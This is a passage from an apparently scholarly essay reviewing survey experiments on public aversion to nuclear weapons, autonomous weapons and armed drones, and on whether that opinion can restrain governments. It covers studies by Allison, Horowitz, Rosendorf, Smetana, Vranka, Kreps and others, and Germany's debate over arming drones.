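In Allison and colleagues' estimates, switching from conventional to nuclear weapons lowered approval by more than going from "some" deaths to "a massive amount". This suggests that the weapon could matter more than casualties, although they conclude that casualties had the strongest influence. A more detailed version of their model, which lets the effect of casualties differ between weapons, can be applied to a strike on Russia with a 65 percent chance of success. It predicts an average rating of about 2.2 for a conventional attack that kills a massive number of people, and about 1.8 for a nuclear attack that kills only some. Yet when asked what had influenced them, 71 percent of people called casualties very important and 58 percent said the same of the weapon, so people may not realize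 how strongly the word "nuclear" affects them.

When Allison and colleagues showed respondents a nuclear strike with a 95 percent chance of success beside a non-nuclear strike with a 65 percent chance, respondents chose the non-nuclear one 76 percent of the time. In *Atomic Aversion*, by contrast, people had preferred the more effective nuclear strike. Allison and colleagues point out that their respondents had several other weapons to choose from, and that the enemy was a nuclear power. Their scenario also did not mention American soldiers' lives, which had been the main reason to use the bomb in the Iran study. Their result is good evidence that Americans dislike nuclear weapons when other means are available, but it does not show that this dislike would persist in a choice like the one in the Iran study.

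It is also uncertain how much of this aversion is moral. The study described the deaths in the same words for each weapon, but respondents may have pictured far more deaths from "a massive amount" when the weapon was nuclear. They might also have worried about retaliation. Allison and colleagues play this down because respondents expected a counterattack almost regardless of the weapon (87.1 percent after a conventional strike and 87.6 percent after a chemical one). But they did not ask how severe the counterattack would be. A respondent could easily have expected a few missiles after a conventional strike and a nuclear war after a nuclear one.

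The aversion was strong but not absolute. Respondents preferred the nuclear strike to a randomly chosen alternative 32.7 percent of the time, whereas 50 percent would have meant indifference. Together with the earlier experiments, this suggests that most people start with a bias against certain kinds of weapon but give it up if the reason is good enough. Even such a bias might restrain a government that has other options, particularly since policymakers' willingness to use nuclear weapons can shift with public preferences.

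### Evidence from outside the United States

Russia is a test of whether public aversion to nuclear use can survive years of official threats. Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too* summarizes an experiment by Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco, published in 2025, on a representative sample of Russians. Approval of using nuclear weapons against NATO had not changed significantly since before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Disapproval was similar whether the conflict was over Crimea or the Baltic states.

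Smetana and Onderco suggest that this stability may reflect two changes that canceled each other out: talk of nuclear use became more normal in Russia, while people grew more afraid of NATO's retaliation. They do not treat the stability as proof of a firm taboo. If their explanation is right, Russians might become more willing to support nuclear use if they stopped fearing a response. The result is still mildly encouraging, because a war and heavy nuclear rhetoric did not produce a public demand for strikes. Some respondents may have answered cautiously, although in wartime Russia caution would not obviously favor the antinuclear answer.

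In June 2023 Sukin and colleagues surveyed 27,250 people in 24 countries. Forty-five percent strongly disagreed that using nuclear weapons can be morally justified, and another 20 percent somewhat disagreed. Strong disagreement ranged from 25 percent in India to 70 percent in Slovakia, with China at 28 percent and the United States at 38 percent. But 53 percent of the whole sample would approve if the United States used nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack on an ally. That would be first use, which the taboo is supposed to prohibit. In every country a majority would approve of a nuclear response to a nuclear attack on an ally.

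Since 65 percent of respondents rejected nuclear use in principle and 53 percent accepted first use in defense of an ally, at least 18 percent did both. Sukin and colleagues do not regard these people as confused. They may prefer a world without nuclear weapons but want protection as long as others have them, or they may apply the principle more strictly to their enemies. According to Sukin and colleagues, Schwartz (2024) found that Americans are more likely to call nuclear use unacceptable by an adversary than by their own government.

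### What carries over to autonomous weapons

The kind of weapon matters to people even when they are told that the death toll is the same. This is the result most helpful to opponents of autonomous weapons, because the word "autonomous" might count against a drone that is just as accurate as one with a human operator. Allison and colleagues did not test this, but recommend that others do. They also found that a new kind of weapon can escape public aversion. Respondents liked cyberattacks at least as much as conventional attacks, perhaps because they think of cyberattacks as bloodless. Autonomous weapons could escape aversion too if people come to associate them with precision.

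A treaty does not guarantee strong public aversion to a weapon either, and no treaty yet covers autonomous weapons. Most countries have joined a treaty banning cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, but the United States has not. Less than a third of the American respondents strongly supported a ban on them, compared with more than two thirds for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

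Nuclear weapons also have a history that autonomous weapons lack. People still recognize images of the destruction in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and campaigners had decades to turn horror at the bombings into a rule against using the bomb. A massacre by an autonomous weapon might have a similar effect. But if armies use such weapons for years without a notorious disaster, the public may come to see them as ordinary, as Radford expected people to see the bomb.

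The line between nuclear and conventional weapons is also much easier to recognize than a limit on autonomy, which is a matter of degree. Opponents of autonomous weapons would have to decide, for example, whether to condemn a drone that attacks unless an officer objects within ten seconds. Tannenwald argues that even the nuclear line had to be created, and then defended as engineers developed smaller weapons, which gives these opponents some hope. But citizens could at least tell when a government had used a nuclear weapon, while they often could not tell how autonomously a drone had acted.

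The moral objections to nuclear and autonomous weapons also differ. According to Tannenwald, the core of the nuclear taboo is the belief that killing innocent people and causing excessive destruction are wrong. If an autonomous weapon made fewer mistakes than soldiers, a public that cared mainly about protecting civilians might come to prefer it. The objection that a machine should never decide to kill would remain, but the nuclear experiments provide no direct evidence of how firm it is, because a person orders the strike in all of them.

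The argument that a weapon saves soldiers' lives probably carries over most easily to military AI. It persuaded most Americans in the Iran study to accept enormous civilian losses, and it was the main reason supporters of autonomous weapons offered in Carpenter's 2013 poll. It is weaker when the alternative is a remote-controlled drone, which already keeps its operator out of danger. Advocates would then need to show another benefit of autonomy, such as a drone's ability to keep working when an enemy jams its radio link.

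### Owning a weapon without using it

All of these experiments tested attitudes toward using nuclear weapons, and the taboo against use does not prohibit building them. Tannenwald says explicitly that it allows states to acquire nuclear weapons and prepare to use them. She also notes in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that arsenals became larger and deadlier during most of the Cold War. Separate rules limit who may have nuclear weapons, and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five states keep theirs pending disarmament.

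Sukin and colleagues asked about building nuclear weapons, and the answers give little reason to expect the public to stop it. In every country, a strong majority supported the UN treaty that bans nuclear weapons. But in eight of the 24 countries, a majority also wanted their own government to acquire nuclear weapons or add to those it had, including 85 percent of Egyptians, 75 percent of Indians and 60 percent of Taiwanese. Support was lower in the Western nuclear powers, where 34 percent of Americans, 36 percent of Britons and 39 percent of the French wanted a larger arsenal.

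South Korea and Turkey are the most informative cases. Half of South Koreans strongly disagreed that nuclear use can be moral, yet 69 percent supported building nuclear weapons. In Turkey the figures were 53 and 66 percent, so at least 19 percent in each country held both views. Both publics were also among the most opposed to the use of autonomous weapons in the 2018 Ipsos poll, but their objection may likewise not extend to owning them.

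## How firm opposition to autonomous weapons is

Opposition to autonomous weapons is widespread, but much of it is easily changed. Researchers have tested it as they tested opposition to nuclear weapons, by describing a weapon that works well and seeing whether people change their minds. In the most detailed experiment, nearly all the American participants preferred a drone with a human pilot at first, but most chose an autonomous drone after reading that it would hit fewer civilians by mistake.

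### Objections that better technology could answer

The fear that autonomous weapons will hit the wrong people depends on the limits of current technology. An objection that does not depend on those limits, such as the belief that no machine should decide to kill, could persist however much the weapons improve.

Fears about errors have a basis in real accidents. The Patriot, a highly automated missile defense system, has mistaken friendly aircraft for enemy missiles. Machine learning systems make unexpected mistakes, and may keep making them because they fail to detect that the situation has changed. In principle, though, a machine could become better than a soldier at avoiding civilians. It has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when the target is uncertain, and it does not panic or want revenge. Someone who objects only to mistaken killings would then have a reason to prefer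 the machine.

The main argument against autonomous weapons that does not depend on how well the technology works concerns human dignity. A soldier can look at a target and decide not to shoot, but the victim of an algorithm has nobody to appeal to, and the machine does not understand what taking a life means. Critics reply that the victim may not care who or what fires, that human soldiers often fall short of the same standard, and that the concept of dignity is too vague to settle the matter.

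An objection about responsibility can be conditional or firm. Suppose an autonomous weapon attacks a wedding, and its commander could not have foreseen this. Punishing the commander seems unfair, and punishing the machine is impossible. Someone who only wants a person to be liable might accept a law that makes commanders answer for whatever their weapons do, but someone who thinks it unjust to punish people for what they could not control would still object, however good the technology became.

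Some contingent objections are unrelated to accuracy. According to Good Authority, a few opponents in Carpenter's 2013 survey worried that terrorists would hack the weapons or that a future tyrannical government would use them against Americans. More accurate targeting would not ease the fear of tyranny and could make it worse.

### Horowitz's experiment and Carpenter's criticism

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, published an experiment in 2016 that tested whether the opposition Carpenter had found would persist when people heard arguments for the weapons. Some respondents answered a question much like Carpenter's, with no further information. Of these, 48 percent opposed autonomous weapons, 38 percent supported them and 15 percent were unsure. Other respondents read scenarios in which the weapons would protect American troops from attack or would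 work better than the alternatives. Support was significantly higher when the weapons seemed more necessary. Horowitz concluded that opposition depends on context, and that it was too early to say that the weapons violate the public conscience that the Martens Clause protects.

Carpenter objected, on Duck of Minerva, that the experiment pushed people in only one direction. Respondents read reasons to favor the weapons, but no version gave supporters a reason to reconsider, such as civilian deaths, malfunctioning robots or a greater risk of war. Carpenter also thought the experiment measured the wrong thing, because the Martens Clause concerns what people think is right, while Horowitz had tested what they would accept for a military advantage. Carpenter compared this with polls on torture, in which a ticking time bomb scenario persuades some people to accept it, although most Americans opposed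 torture throughout George W. Bush's presidency.

Horowitz replied that some respondents had read that the weapons were no more effective than others. None read that they were less effective, because Carpenter had already shown that people oppose them by default, and saying so would presumably have increased the opposition. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, a longer version of the reply, Horowitz also questioned whether moral and practical reasons can be separated so neatly. One person may want to protect civilians because killing them is wrong, and another because civilian deaths make a war look illegitimate.

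Carpenter's criticism seriously weakens these results as evidence of the public conscience, but it matters less to whether opinion can restrain a government. A government that wants autonomous weapons will tell its citizens that the weapons save soldiers' lives, and opposition that gives way to this argument will not restrain it for long. In a real debate, however, opponents would respond, and an experiment that presents only one side cannot show where opinion would settle after people heard both.

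The favorable scenarios may also have persuaded fewer opponents than Horowitz's conclusion suggests. Carpenter pointed out that 50 percent of respondents still opposed the weapons after reading a favorable scenario. That is slightly more than the 48 percent who opposed them without one. If the two questions were comparable, the extra support came from people who had been unsure. Horowitz surveyed a convenience sample (people who were easy to recruit), so the exact percentages may not hold for Americans in general.

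### A choice between two drones

*Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023), by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka, avoids part of Carpenter's criticism. The researchers gave the autonomous weapon a moral advantage, in that it would mistake fewer civilians for targets.

In the scenario, the UN-mandated force fighting the Islamist insurgent group Boko Haram in Nigeria had learned of a suspected training camp in a village. Either drone, remote-controlled or autonomous, would keep the UN troops out of danger, but civilians might be mistaken for insurgents and killed.

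The control group read nothing more. Two groups read that, according to data from previous operations, the two drones were equally likely to misidentify civilians. One of these groups also read that military officers would be accountable for any unlawful killing. The last two groups read that the remote-controlled drone was more likely to misidentify civilians, by a modest margin in one group and a large margin in the other. Everyone then said which drone the commander should use. The shares in the table are calculated from the reported group sizes and odds ratios.

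| What respondents read about the risk to civilians | Respondents | Chose the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| No comparison (control group) | 216 | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | 202 | 14% |
| Equal for both drones, with accountable officers | 189 | 16% |
| Modestly higher for the remote-controlled drone | 188 | 62% |
| Much higher for the remote-controlled drone | 204 | 67% |

When the risk was equal, 28 people chose the autonomous drone and 174 did not. When the autonomous drone had a modest advantage, 117 chose it and 71 did not. The share choosing it rose from 14 to 62 percent, about four and a half times its earlier level. The researchers expressed this increase as an odds ratio of 10.24. Odds are the number of people who chose the autonomous drone divided by the number who did not, and they rose from 0.16 to 1.65.

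Fear of errors clearly explains some of the aversion. Another 300 Americans read the control group's scenario and estimated the risk of hitting the wrong target. On average, they put it at about 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the remote-controlled one. People who read no comparison of the two therefore probably already assumed that the autonomous drone was less accurate.

But fear of errors cannot fully explain the preference for a human pilot. If it did, people who read that the risk was equal would have split about evenly between the drones, yet 86 percent of them still wanted the human pilot. Most people evidently had some other reason to prefer a human, or did not quite believe that the risk was equal. Still, for about half of all respondents, a modest reduction in the risk to civilians was enough to outweigh their preference for human control, so that preference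 was much weaker than a taboo.

A minority kept the human pilot even when the autonomous drone was safer for civilians. The share was 38 percent in the group where the drone was modestly safer and 33 percent in the group where it was much safer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many of these people were probably acting on principle, because if they had been weighing civilian deaths, more of them should have switched when the drone's advantage grew. However, the groups were fairly small, and the results are compatible with a real rise in support for the drone of up to about 14 points.

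The number of holdouts is only a rough guide to how many people object on principle. Some holdouts may have simply doubted the figures, which would make the principled group smaller. But the count may also miss some principled objectors, because respondents who answered "neither" then had to pick one of the drones. Someone who would support a ban on autonomous weapons might still have picked the safer drone for this strike.

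The researchers also asked people to explain their choices. Most of those in the control group who preferred the remote-controlled drone mentioned errors. Fewer objected on principle, saying for example that killing "needs to be done by human hands". In Carpenter's survey, by contrast, most opponents gave moral reasons. This is probably partly because the drone scenario warned everyone about mistaken targets, whereas Carpenter asked only how people felt about the weapons. The two kinds of reason also overlap. One respondent thought the autonomous drone was more likely to kill innocent civilians because a human "can make the moral choice not to fire". Better sensors might reassure this person about accuracy but would not enable the drone to make that moral choice.

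### Accountability and dignity

Telling people that officers would be accountable made no measurable difference to their choice. The researchers repeated this comparison in a larger sample and again found no effect. Respondents may have assumed that someone would answer for civilian deaths anyway, or doubted that the promise meant much.

People recognize the accountability problem when a survey raises it. In another survey of 1,037 Americans, 57 percent said it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilian deaths caused by an autonomous drone. Yet those who thought so were no less likely to choose the autonomous drone. Only 8 of the 216 people in the control group mentioned responsibility in their own words. In the 2020 Ipsos poll, 53 percent of opponents agreed that autonomous weapons would be unaccountable, but many of them were probably accepting an argument the pollster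 offered rather than giving their own reason for opposing the weapons.

A month later, the researchers surveyed 836 of the original respondents again, this time about dignity. They asked how far respondents agreed that even terrorists should be treated with dignity and that only humans should be allowed to kill humans. They also asked whether a machine that executes prisoners would violate their dignity more seriously than a human executioner would. Respondents with stronger concerns about dignity were more likely to have chosen the human pilot. But among those who had read that the autonomous drone was even modestly safer for civilians, this concern had no clear link to their choice.

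That evidence is weak, because the link between dignity and the choice of drone disappeared when the researchers weighted their sample to match the population. The survey of 1,037 Americans gives another reason to doubt that dignity drives the opposition. Seventy-one percent saw no difference in dignity between being killed by a remote-controlled drone and by an autonomous one, although 41 percent thought that killing by a computer program was less ethical. Many Americans therefore share the campaigners' moral unease but not their main argument for it. Campaigners have also applied that argument to weapons that people steer. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots warned in 2024 that remote platforms can reduce their targets "to data points", as Lushenko (2025) notes in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*. If so, dignity is a reason to worry about drones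 in general and gives the public little reason to single out autonomous ones.

### The same question in four countries

In *Mind over Metal* (2026), Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka worked with Anja Dahlmann to test whether Americans are unusually willing to give up their objection to autonomous weapons when a weapon performs well, and whether they care less about how a machine treats its targets when those targets are insurgents. The experiment, run in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, varied the risk of hitting the wrong target and described the enemy as either a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

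People in all four countries responded similarly to the information about risk, according to a summary by Peace Research Center Prague, which Smetana heads. The type of enemy had no significant effect. Support was higher in China than in the other three countries, which fits the 2026 survey by Jungherr and colleagues.

The result about the enemy makes the American findings more relevant to an arms race, since states race mainly to prepare for war with other states. The experiment gives no sign that opposition would be firmer in a war between great powers than in a fight against terrorists. The similar response to risk also means that Germans, who were among the least accepting of an autonomous defense system in Jungherr and colleagues' survey, may be no firmer in their opposition than the Chinese. If autonomous weapons become more accurate, opposition would probably weaken in all four countries.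 That would at least make it less likely that public opinion restrains one government but not its rival.

### Which kinds of reasoning are stable

People who object to autonomous weapons on moral grounds may still change their minds. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, argue that the stability of an attitude toward these weapons depends on whether people hold it as a moral conviction, and on whether they are concerned with what the weapon inherently is or with the results of using it. These two distinctions produce four kinds of reasoning, which Horowitz and Maxey (2020) named in an early draft. The names seem to fit the distinctions as follows, with an invented example of each objection.

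| | Concerned with results | Concerned with the weapon itself |
|---|---|---|
| Moral conviction | Moral outcome: "It will kill innocent people." | Moral instinct: "A machine should never decide to kill." |
| No moral conviction | Operational outcome: "It will fail in battle." | Technology skepticism: "I don't trust a computer with a weapon." |

Moral instinct should be the most stable reason for opposing autonomous weapons, because improving the weapons doesn't address it. Operational objections should be the least stable, since a few successful missions could remove them. Technology skepticism is harder to predict. People might get used to the weapons, but in the American surveys of 2018 and 2020, respondents who knew more about AI were no more favorable to them.

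People who judge autonomous weapons by their moral consequences could switch from opposing them to supporting them without changing their values. If an autonomous drone killed fewer civilians than a human pilot, their conviction that armies must protect civilians would give them a reason to support the drone. They might then defend it as strongly as they had once opposed it.

Horowitz and Maxey checked these categories in two waves of the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large survey of Americans. Moral conviction was common, but opponents had different reasons, and some attitudes depended on results, especially the protection of civilians. This fits the drone experiment, where accuracy affected people's choices far more than accountability did. A poll can therefore record many deeply felt moral objections and overstate how many people would still object to a better weapon.

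### What is likely to last as the weapons improve

The most durable part of the opposition is the belief that a machine should not decide to kill, which perhaps a third of Americans hold firmly. About that many still chose the human pilot when the autonomous drone was much safer for civilians. The 2020 Ipsos poll suggests a similar number. Fifty-five percent of Americans opposed the weapons, and two thirds of opponents across all countries said that the weapons cross a moral line. If the same share of American opponents held this view, they made up about 36 percent of the public. The match may be a coincidence, because picking a reason from a list is much easier than sticking to it when lives are at stake.

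Opposition based on errors is larger, and it should shrink as the weapons improve, though perhaps more slowly than their error rates do. The drone experiment presented those rates as facts, but in a real debate they would come from an army or a manufacturer, and many people would not believe them. Psychologists have also found that people forgive mistakes by humans more readily than mistakes by machines, and often stop trusting an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms a person. One notorious massacre by an autonomous weapon might therefore affect opinion more than years of low error rates. The weapons may also never become more accurate than people in wars where fighters pose as civilians.

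Campaigners thus have to choose which argument to emphasize. Warnings about unreliable robots can win over many people now, but a government could later answer them by building a more reliable robot. *Algorithmic Aversion?* recommends combining these warnings with the argument that automated killing is wrong in itself. That seems sensible, as long as campaigners do not assume that a large coalition will be a firm one. Even people who would oppose an accurate weapon may reconsider for other reasons, since Americans' opposition to developing such weapons weakens when a rival builds them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025).

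All of the drone experiments measured opinion about using the weapons, not developing them. Fear of errors is an especially weak reason to oppose development, because an army has to build an autonomous drone, train its software and test it many times to show that it is safer than a human pilot. Citizens who object only because the technology is unreliable could support all of that work without contradicting themselves, as the many Americans who favor research without deployment already do. If the work succeeded, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka expect that the public might begin to demand the weapons. That demand would give a government another reason to race.

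## What armed drones showed about casualties, distance and blame

Citizens may restrain their government from using force partly because they see and suffer the consequences, so a weapon that keeps their country's soldiers out of danger could weaken that restraint. Armed drones are the best test of this so far, because the United States has carried out hundreds of strikes with them since 2001. In experiments, Americans were only slightly more willing to support an attack by drones than one by ground troops, and their support fell sharply when they read about civilian deaths. Public restraint may therefore depend largely on whether citizens hear about those deaths and can connect them to a weapon. Deaths are harder to connect to targeting software than to a drone.

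### How a safer weapon could weaken restraint

The argument starts from casualty aversion, the tendency of public support for a war to fall as a country's own soldiers die. Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, trace the idea to the political scientist John Mueller, who found that support fell steadily as American losses grew. Leaders who expect this reaction have a reason to avoid wars likely to kill many of their soldiers, or to fight from a distance. In 1999, for example, NATO fought over Kosovo without ground troops.

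Drones can keep their pilots even further from danger, thousands of miles from the battlefield. When the American pilot Scott O'Grady went down over Bosnia in 1995, his six days evading capture became a major media event. The loss of a Predator drone there that August attracted much less attention. Critics such as John Kaag and Sarah Kreps conclude that leaders with such weapons may no longer need the public's permission to go to war. In a 2013 speech quoted in Just Security's *Social Science Data on Public Reactions to Drone Strikes and Civilian Casualties*, President Barack Obama conceded that precision and secrecy could end up "shielding our government from the public scrutiny that a troop deployment invites".

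Researchers disagree about how strong casualty aversion is. Public support for the American mission in Somalia was already falling before the 1993 battle that killed 18 soldiers, although many accounts blame that battle for the withdrawal. Other work finds that the public tolerates losses better when it expects to win. But casualty aversion can affect policy as long as leaders believe that voters will punish them for casualties, and many American officials seem to believe this.

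Casualty aversion also gives governments a reason to build unmanned weapons. A leader who fears the public reaction to dead soldiers can avoid a war or buy machines to fight it. The same public attitude could make some wars less likely and also speed up an arms race in drones.

One objection to critics of drones is that drones may replace deadlier force. Critics blame American drones for as many as 800 civilian deaths in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, and some estimates are much higher. By the US military's count, about 66,000 civilians died in Iraq between 2004 and 2009, but that was a full-scale war and the count includes people killed by insurgents, so the comparison makes drones look better than it should. A fairer comparison is with what the United States would have done without drones. In Afghanistan, where its troops were already fighting, a drone could take the place of a bomber. The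 United States probably would not have invaded Pakistan, so many of the roughly 122 drone strikes there in 2010 probably did not replace other uses of force. Daniel Brunstetter and Megan Braun expect drones to make major wars less likely and small ones easier to start.

### How much soldiers' safety changes support

Walsh and Schulzke showed 1,000 Americans a mock news story about al Qaeda training camps in Yemen. Some read that the United States would attack with drones, which would put no American personnel at risk. Others read that it would use crewed aircraft or paratroopers. The odds of answering "definitely attack", the strongest level of support, were 28 percent lower in the paratrooper group than in the drone group. If half of the drone group had given that answer, about 42 percent of the paratrooper group would have. A second sample of 1,202 people gave similar results.

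Drones and crewed aircraft received about the same support. Americans have grown used to wars in which enemies rarely shoot down their planes, so crewed air power may already have provided most of the political advantage of drones. Respondents expected a ground attack to cause more American casualties, but not to fail more often or kill more civilians. This suggests that they preferred drones to a ground attack mainly because drones kept soldiers safer.

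Another experiment tested whether drones make people more willing to support avoidable attacks. About 1,150 people read about an American plan to help Iraqi troops defend a bridge, and half learned that alternatives, such as sending the Iraqis weapons, were likely to work. Learning this made people 10 to 20 percent less likely to support the attack, and the effect was similar whether the plan used drones, aircraft or ground troops. This is reassuring about the public's judgment, but a government that wants to strike has little reason to publicize the alternatives.

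European results support the same conclusion. *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes* (Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein, 2025) adapted the Yemen story for 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany, with each country's forces making the attack. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 whether the attack should go ahead and how likely the attack was to kill their own country's soldiers.

| Planned attack | Support | Expected risk to own soldiers |
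|---|---|---|
| Paratroopers | 3.77 | 5.07 |
| Drones | 4.00 | 3.99 |
| Drones, with a reminder that no soldiers would be at risk | 4.06 | 3.46 |

The reminder clearly lowered the risk people expected but barely changed their support. Alparone and colleagues suggest that casualty aversion may be mainly an American phenomenon, a legacy of Vietnam and later wars. Their experiment cannot establish this, because the word "drone" alone had lowered the expected risk by a full point before anyone read the reminder, and because they did not run the same test on Americans.

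These experiments make it unlikely that drones turn a reluctant public into an eager one. They provide less evidence about whether people pay attention to strikes, which matters more for the premise that citizens notice what their government does and act on it. A survey makes people think about a strike, but in ordinary life they may never notice one that kills none of their own soldiers, in which case a leader may not need more public support.

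The scenarios also involve terrorists who can hardly hit back. In a war between the United States and China, missiles could kill thousands of soldiers at bases and on ships even if drones did much of the fighting. Casualty aversion would still give leaders a reason to avoid that war, but it would not stop them preparing for it, because building weapons in peacetime kills few soldiers.

### Civilian deaths as the remaining cost

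Support for drone strikes depends heavily on what people know about the victims. Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, noticed that polls usually described the targets simply as terrorists. As Kreps explained in Good Authority, 52 percent of Americans supported strikes when the question described the targets that way. Support fell to 29 percent when the question raised doubts about whether the targets were fighters, and to 27 percent when it mentioned civilians killed nearby. Doubts about the strikes' legal authorization made no significant difference.

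The size of the drop partly reflects the wording, which suggested that more civilians may have died than anyone had reported. Some people may have been reacting to the hint of a cover-up. In Europe, where the reminders carried no such hint, the effects were smaller. A reminder about civilian casualties lowered support by 0.27 standard deviations, and doubt about the targets' identity lowered it by 0.23. Each drop was still at least twice the 0.11 gain from sending drones instead of paratroopers.

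Public support for drone strikes also depends on who raises the legal objections. Kreps and Wallace (2016), in *International law, military effectiveness, and public support for drone strikes*, used a survey of about 2,000 American adults to compare legal criticism with claims that the strikes work. International organizations that cited legal principles influenced opinion more than the government did when it called the strikes legal and effective, according to Peace Science Digest's *International Influence on U.S. Public Support for Drone Strikes*. A reply on OpenGlobalRights objected that the experiment left out the risk to a country's own soldiers. The omission matters because a government defending drones would surely mention that risk.

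Scholars also dispute why Americans react to foreign deaths. One camp described by Inkstick, a security news site, believes people have learned to judge wars by humanitarian law. Another believes they care mainly about winning and bringing their troops home. An experiment by Walsh and Schulzke counts against the second view, because doubt about whether drones would kill only fighters reduced support more than learning that the targeted group had never attacked the United States.

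Precise weapons may even make each civilian death more politically damaging. In 2013 Walsh and Schulzke had people read about a planned strike in Pakistan. One group read that only 3 percent of those killed in similar drone strikes had been civilians, while others read about bombing in which the share was 35 or 50 percent. Everyone then learned that the strike had killed civilians. Satisfaction fell by 0.63 points on a 5-point scale in the drone group and hardly changed in the bombing groups. The drone group had been more supportive at the start, so its satisfaction had more room to drop. Satisfaction fell almost as much (0.59 points) when the aircraft were equally precise but had crews, so people were reacting to the failure to be as precise as promised, not to the absence of a pilot. Governments that promote autonomous weapons as unusually accurate could face the same disappointment.

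Criticism of civilian deaths helped change American policy. In 2013 Obama began to require near certainty that a strike would kill no civilians. Civilian deaths in Pakistan then fell from about 13 a month to one or fewer, according to *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* (2022), by Paul Lushenko. However, most Americans supported the strikes in ordinary polls, and much of the criticism came from abroad. The criticism also restrained how the United States used its drones, but not whether it built more.

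### Where the blame goes

*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three experiments on a representative sample of Americans that varied how much autonomy a drone had. The more autonomy it had, the less people blamed its operator for a mistake that killed civilians. Their interpersonal trust, the kind people place in one another, also declined. Their trust in the system's reliability hardly changed, so greater confidence in the machine does not explain why they blamed the operator less.

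The effect on restraint depends on where the rest of the blame goes. If people blame the general or minister who decided to send the machine, leaders have more to fear from a mistake. They have less to fear if people treat the deaths as a technical accident, and autonomy then gives them political protection as well as a military advantage. People would blame the operator less in either case, so this result doesn't show which is happening. An experiment could distinguish the two by asking how much people blame the operator, the commander, the manufacturer and the president in the same scenario.

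Lushenko's 2022 study is weak evidence that governments can reduce their own share of the blame. In March 2021, 555 Americans read that an unnamed country's drone had killed a terrorist and one civilian. They held the country almost half a point more responsible, on a 10-point scale, when it had acted without consulting its allies than when the allies could approve its strikes. But people blamed a country whose allies could approve its strikes about as much as a control group did, and that group was told nothing about allies or how the country used drones. Lushenko therefore overstates the result in writing that allied approval can absolve a country of blame for a civilian death in a battlefield strike. Still, if sharing a decision with allies reduces blame a little, sharing it with a machine might do the same.

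Distance may also change how people see the victims. Some scholars argue that remote weapons dehumanize their targets and so increase public support for killing them. Lushenko and co-authors designed an experiment to test this on Americans and Israelis. It varies whether the target is presented in words or images and whether an operator or a machine makes the decision. Lushenko's November 2025 article and the conference abstract *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies* (2026) give expectations but no results, so the claim remains unproven.

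In earlier experiments, the target's skin color, sex and location did little to raise support for American strikes. Support was highest among people who had read none of these details. People may therefore find it easier to accept the killing of an anonymous target, whatever the weapon.

### Germany's long delay

Germany's debate over armed drones shows that a visible controversy can delay a weapon for years. German forces leased drones from Israel but used them only for reconnaissance. In 2014 Ursula von der Leyen, then defense minister, promised that the military would deploy armed drones only within the law and with parliament's consent. Many people associated armed drones with American targeted killings. In late 2020 the Social Democrats, the junior party in the governing coalition, refused to approve them. Their co-leader Norbert Walter-Borjans said the line between defending soldiers'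 lives and "killing with a joystick" was extremely thin.

Supporters answered that armed drones would protect soldiers. Soldiers testified that they had watched attacks on German camps through unarmed drones and could do nothing to defend their comrades. According to Alparone and colleagues, this argument won wide support in parliament.

Parliament's budget committee approved missiles for the drones in April 2022, less than two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The invasion probably made the purchase easier, but the Social Democrats had changed their position before it. They accepted armed drones in the coalition agreement of November 2021, on condition that the drones would protect soldiers and operate under binding rules. The same agreement rejected lethal autonomous weapons outside human control, so the party's opposition had shifted from armed drones to autonomy.

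It is less clear that voters had changed their minds. Alparone and colleagues surveyed Germans in May 2022, a month after the approval. Respondents did not support a drone strike significantly more or less than an attack by paratroopers, even when they read that drones would keep soldiers safe. That argument had persuaded politicians but may have mattered less to the public.

Germany's long delay in arming its drones is good evidence that public opposition can restrain a government when a party takes it up and parliament has to vote. But Germany still flew the drones unarmed and learned how to operate them, which made it easier to arm them later.

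Italy debated drones much less. Of 837 articles from the newspaper La Stampa that researchers analyzed for 2001 to 2016, only 44 used the word "drones". In 2015 the United States agreed to arm Italy's drones, and from 2016 Italy let American drones fly from a base in Sicily. Alparone and colleagues suspect that the lack of coverage let the Italian government avoid public scrutiny. Even though armed drones are physically visible, citizens are unlikely to object to them if nobody draws attention to them.

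### How much of military AI citizens can see

Targeting software is much harder to see than a drone. It needs no runway of its own and leaves no wreckage. When a crewed aircraft bombs a target that a program recommended, the crater is the same as if an analyst had found the target without the software.

Such software can still change a war. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, notes that it influences how people respond to recommended targets and that it can recommend lawful ones quickly. Citizens might notice results such as more strikes in a day, but they could not tell how much the software contributed, or whether officers checked each recommendation carefully or approved them all after a few seconds.

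Secrecy makes this worse, although it did not keep drones out of public debate. Journalists could still investigate explosions, collect missile fragments and interview survivors. They can also investigate deaths involving military software, but they need records or a source inside the military or the company that built the program to learn what it recommended.

Citizens may also have less time to object to military AI. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, writes that Cold War systems spent years in trials, while algorithms can go from the laboratory to the battlefield in months. Germany debated armed drones for most of a decade, and its parliament could refuse the purchase. A military that adds a targeting function through a software update may not need a parliamentary vote at all.

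## Whether voters punish leaders who break their word

Voters might punish a government for making a software update it had promised not to make, even if they would otherwise never have noticed the update. A public pledge not to build or field autonomous weapons gives citizens a definite standard to hold their leaders to, and it could restrain even a leader who wants the weapons. In experiments, Americans punish presidents who break a promise of restraint, but the penalty is modest and almost disappears when the president cites new information.

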